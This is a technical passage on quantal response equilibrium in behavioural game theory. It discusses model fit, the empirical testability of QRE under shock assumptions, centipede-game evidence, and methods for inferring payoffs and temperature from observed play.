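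Ling and colleagues measured fit by log loss, which is lower when the model gives the observed choices higher probability. Random choice scored 1.833 and the fitted model scored 1.422. Adding players' age and education lowered the loss only to 1.419. The fitted temperatures were lower for better-educated players and for those in their mid-twenties and thirties.

The temperature τ also fell by a factor of about ten from one stage to the next. Each new card has ten possible values, so the probability of reaching any particular decision falls by the same factor. With dilated entropy, the effective temperature is τ divided by that probability, so it stayed roughly constant, and the drop in τ does not mean that players became ten times more careful. An AQRE with one temperature might describe this pattern more simply, but Ling and colleagues compared their model only with random choice. A one-player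 game also cannot test whether people correctly anticipate others' mistakes.

### Can QRE fit anything?

A good fit is weak evidence for a model that could have fitted any data, as QRE can in a single normal-form game when the payoff shocks are unrestricted. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that QRE can still match any behaviour in which every option has positive probability if the shocks must be independent or must all have the same distribution. It may not be able to if both conditions are imposed.

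Their construction for shocks with the same distribution is simple. Suppose that one option is worth 1 less than another, and that the better option's shock is uniform between −10 and 10. The worse option's shock is 2 higher than the better option's, or 18 lower when adding 2 would take it above 10. Both shocks are then uniform between −10 and 10, but the worse option looks better 90% of the time. Changing the numbers gives any other percentage, and the same construction works separately at each decision in an AQRE.

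The standard reply is that applied work assumes independent and identically distributed shocks, so options with higher expected payoffs must have higher probabilities. According to Goeree and colleagues, this means that when a player has K options, at most 1/K! of possible behaviour is consistent with QRE, which is 1/2 for two options and 1/24 for four. The logit form with a single λ is stricter still, and usually allows only a curve of possible behaviour.

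Data can violate these restrictions. At the last move of the four-move centipede game, 43 players took and 14 passed. Passing at move 3 therefore earned Player 1 an average of $2.18, compared with $1.60 for taking. Any AQRE with independent, identically distributed shocks requires Player 1 to pass more than half the time at that move, but 64% took. Risk aversion could explain this. Chance might too, since taking would be the better choice if the true rate of passing at the last move were below one in seven.

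Assuming that the shocks have the same distribution across games makes further tests possible. Haile and colleagues show that when payoffs change and a player's options are ranked by how much their payoffs improved, the top option must be at least as likely to be chosen as before. The same is true of the combined probability of the top two, the top three, and so on. This holds for any fixed distribution, logit or not.

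The record on such tests is mixed. In a price-setting experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe, a λ from an earlier experiment on a different game predicted an average price of 128. The observed average was 121, and the Nash equilibrium price was 60. But Haile and colleagues note that most studies estimate a new λ for each treatment. One study that formally tested a fixed distribution rejected it, and another found that it predicted poorly across games. The reply therefore answers the charge that QRE is untestable only when researchers keep λ fixed, and the centipede data show how much worse the fit can be when they do.

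### Working backwards from play to payoffs

Experimenters usually know the payoffs and estimate τ, but someone observing a real conflict or market may know neither. The logit response depends only on payoffs divided by τ, so an observer can't distinguish careful players with small stakes from careless players with large ones by their behaviour alone.

Even a known τ leaves many possible payoff tables. Ling and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that an n × m table has nm unknown payoffs, while the equilibrium provides only about n + m equations. For example, the earlier game with payoffs [[3, −1], [−1, 1]] has the same QRE at τ = 1, to two decimal places, as

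[[6.68, −2.66], [−4.21, 2.45]].

The two games are not equivalent, because in the Nash equilibrium Player 1 chooses the first row with probability 0.33 in the original game and 0.42 in the new one. Researchers could tell the games apart by observing play at several temperatures or with known changes to the payoffs.

The same counting applies to game trees. Kuhn poker has 30 endings, but its 12 information sets have two moves each, so they provide only 12 equations. Researchers therefore need to assume some structure, such as payoffs that depend on a few unknown numbers.

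Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate such numbers and τ together. They assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights θ. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the players' strategies from how often they choose each option.
2. Use the log-odds of these choices to estimate θ/τ by least squares.
3. Assume that θ has length 1, and use this to separate θ from τ.

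The solution is unique if the equations distinguish all the weights and play is not completely uniform. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. But the third step assumes the scale, so if the true length is 5, the estimated τ is five times too small, although the relative sizes of the weights are still correct. Virk and colleagues tested the method on simulated table games and Markov games, not on human play or trees with hidden information.

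The problem can arise again in the laboratory, because experimenters know how much money players receive but not how they value it. At the last move of the four-move centipede game, passing costs Player 2 $1.60 and gives Player 1 an extra $5.60. The observed take rate of 0.754 is equally consistent with a selfish player with τ = 1.43 and a player with τ = 0.43 who values each dollar for the opponent at 20 cents. These two explanations also predict the same take rate at the last move of the six-move game, where both amounts are four times as large. A constant-sum game can help separate them, because the opponent gains only as much as the player gives up.
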